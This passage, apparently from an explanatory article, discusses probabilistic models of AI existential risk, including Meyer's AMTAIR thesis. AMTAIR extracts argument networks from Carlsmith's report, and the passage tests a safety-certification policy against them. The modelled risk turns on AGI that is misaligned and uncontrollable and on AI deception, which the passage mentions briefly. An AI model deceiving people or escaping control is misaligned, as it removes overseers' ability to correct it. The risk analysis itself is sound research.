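The result also depends on whether people can recognise a dangerous system, which the basic formula leaves out. The author gives them a 50% chance of doing so by 2070. If they recognise that the AGI is misaligned and uncontrollable, the chance that they have an incentive to use it falls from 80% to 1%. The risk would be about 0.2% if they always recognised the danger and about 2.9% if they never did. The network has no event for research assistants, though someone could add one that affects both alignment and people's ability to recognise failure.

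### Extracting networks from written arguments

Building such a network by hand takes a long time, and the result reflects one person's reading of the arguments. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis (Meyer, 2025), proposes using language models to build the network instead. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, first identifies the claims in a text and which ones influence which others. It then adds probabilities, using the writer's own where they are given and otherwise estimating them from phrases such as "likely".

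The system produced a network of 23 claims and 29 links from Carlsmith's report. The network includes much that a product of six numbers leaves out, such as competitive pressure, deception and people's attempts to correct a failure. Several claims affect more than one other claim, and such common causes can change the result.

Meyer also asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network from another paper, on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* reports that they took four to six hours each, while the software took less than two minutes. The two people agreed closely on the main claims and links, but their probabilities for the same link differed by as much as 30 percentage points because the paper used expressions like "may intensify" that readers can interpret in many ways.

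Speed is useful only if the networks are accurate, and the evidence on that is slight. The chapter leaves systematic testing to future work and mostly describes what such tests would probably find. Its simplest demonstration, which involves rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, also contains a mistake. The published table gives wet grass a 32% chance and the sprinkler a 45% chance, but its conditional probabilities imply the reverse. A program could easily check for this kind of error, but it would be harder to notice that the software had represented an argument incorrectly.

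Some of the failures may be informative. The thesis's *Discussion* chapter says that when the software can't tell whether one claim supports another, the original text is often ambiguous. Human readers may fill in such gaps without realising it.

A finished network makes it easy to estimate the effect of a policy. Meyer considers a rule that AI systems must pass a safety certification before deployment. He assumes it would lower the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and finds that Carlsmith's 5% risk would fall to about 1.2%. Reducing the 5% in the same proportion gives a similar answer, 0.7% to 1.4%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from the assumption that certification is 80–90% effective, which Meyer bases loosely on regulation in other fields.

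The same software could extract networks from the work of dozens of writers and test a policy in each one, which would show whether the policy helps only if a particular writer is right. The comparison would have to allow for differences between readers. In the invented example, changing h from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the risk from 16.2% to 25.9%, and two readers' networks could differ by that much even if both came from the same text.
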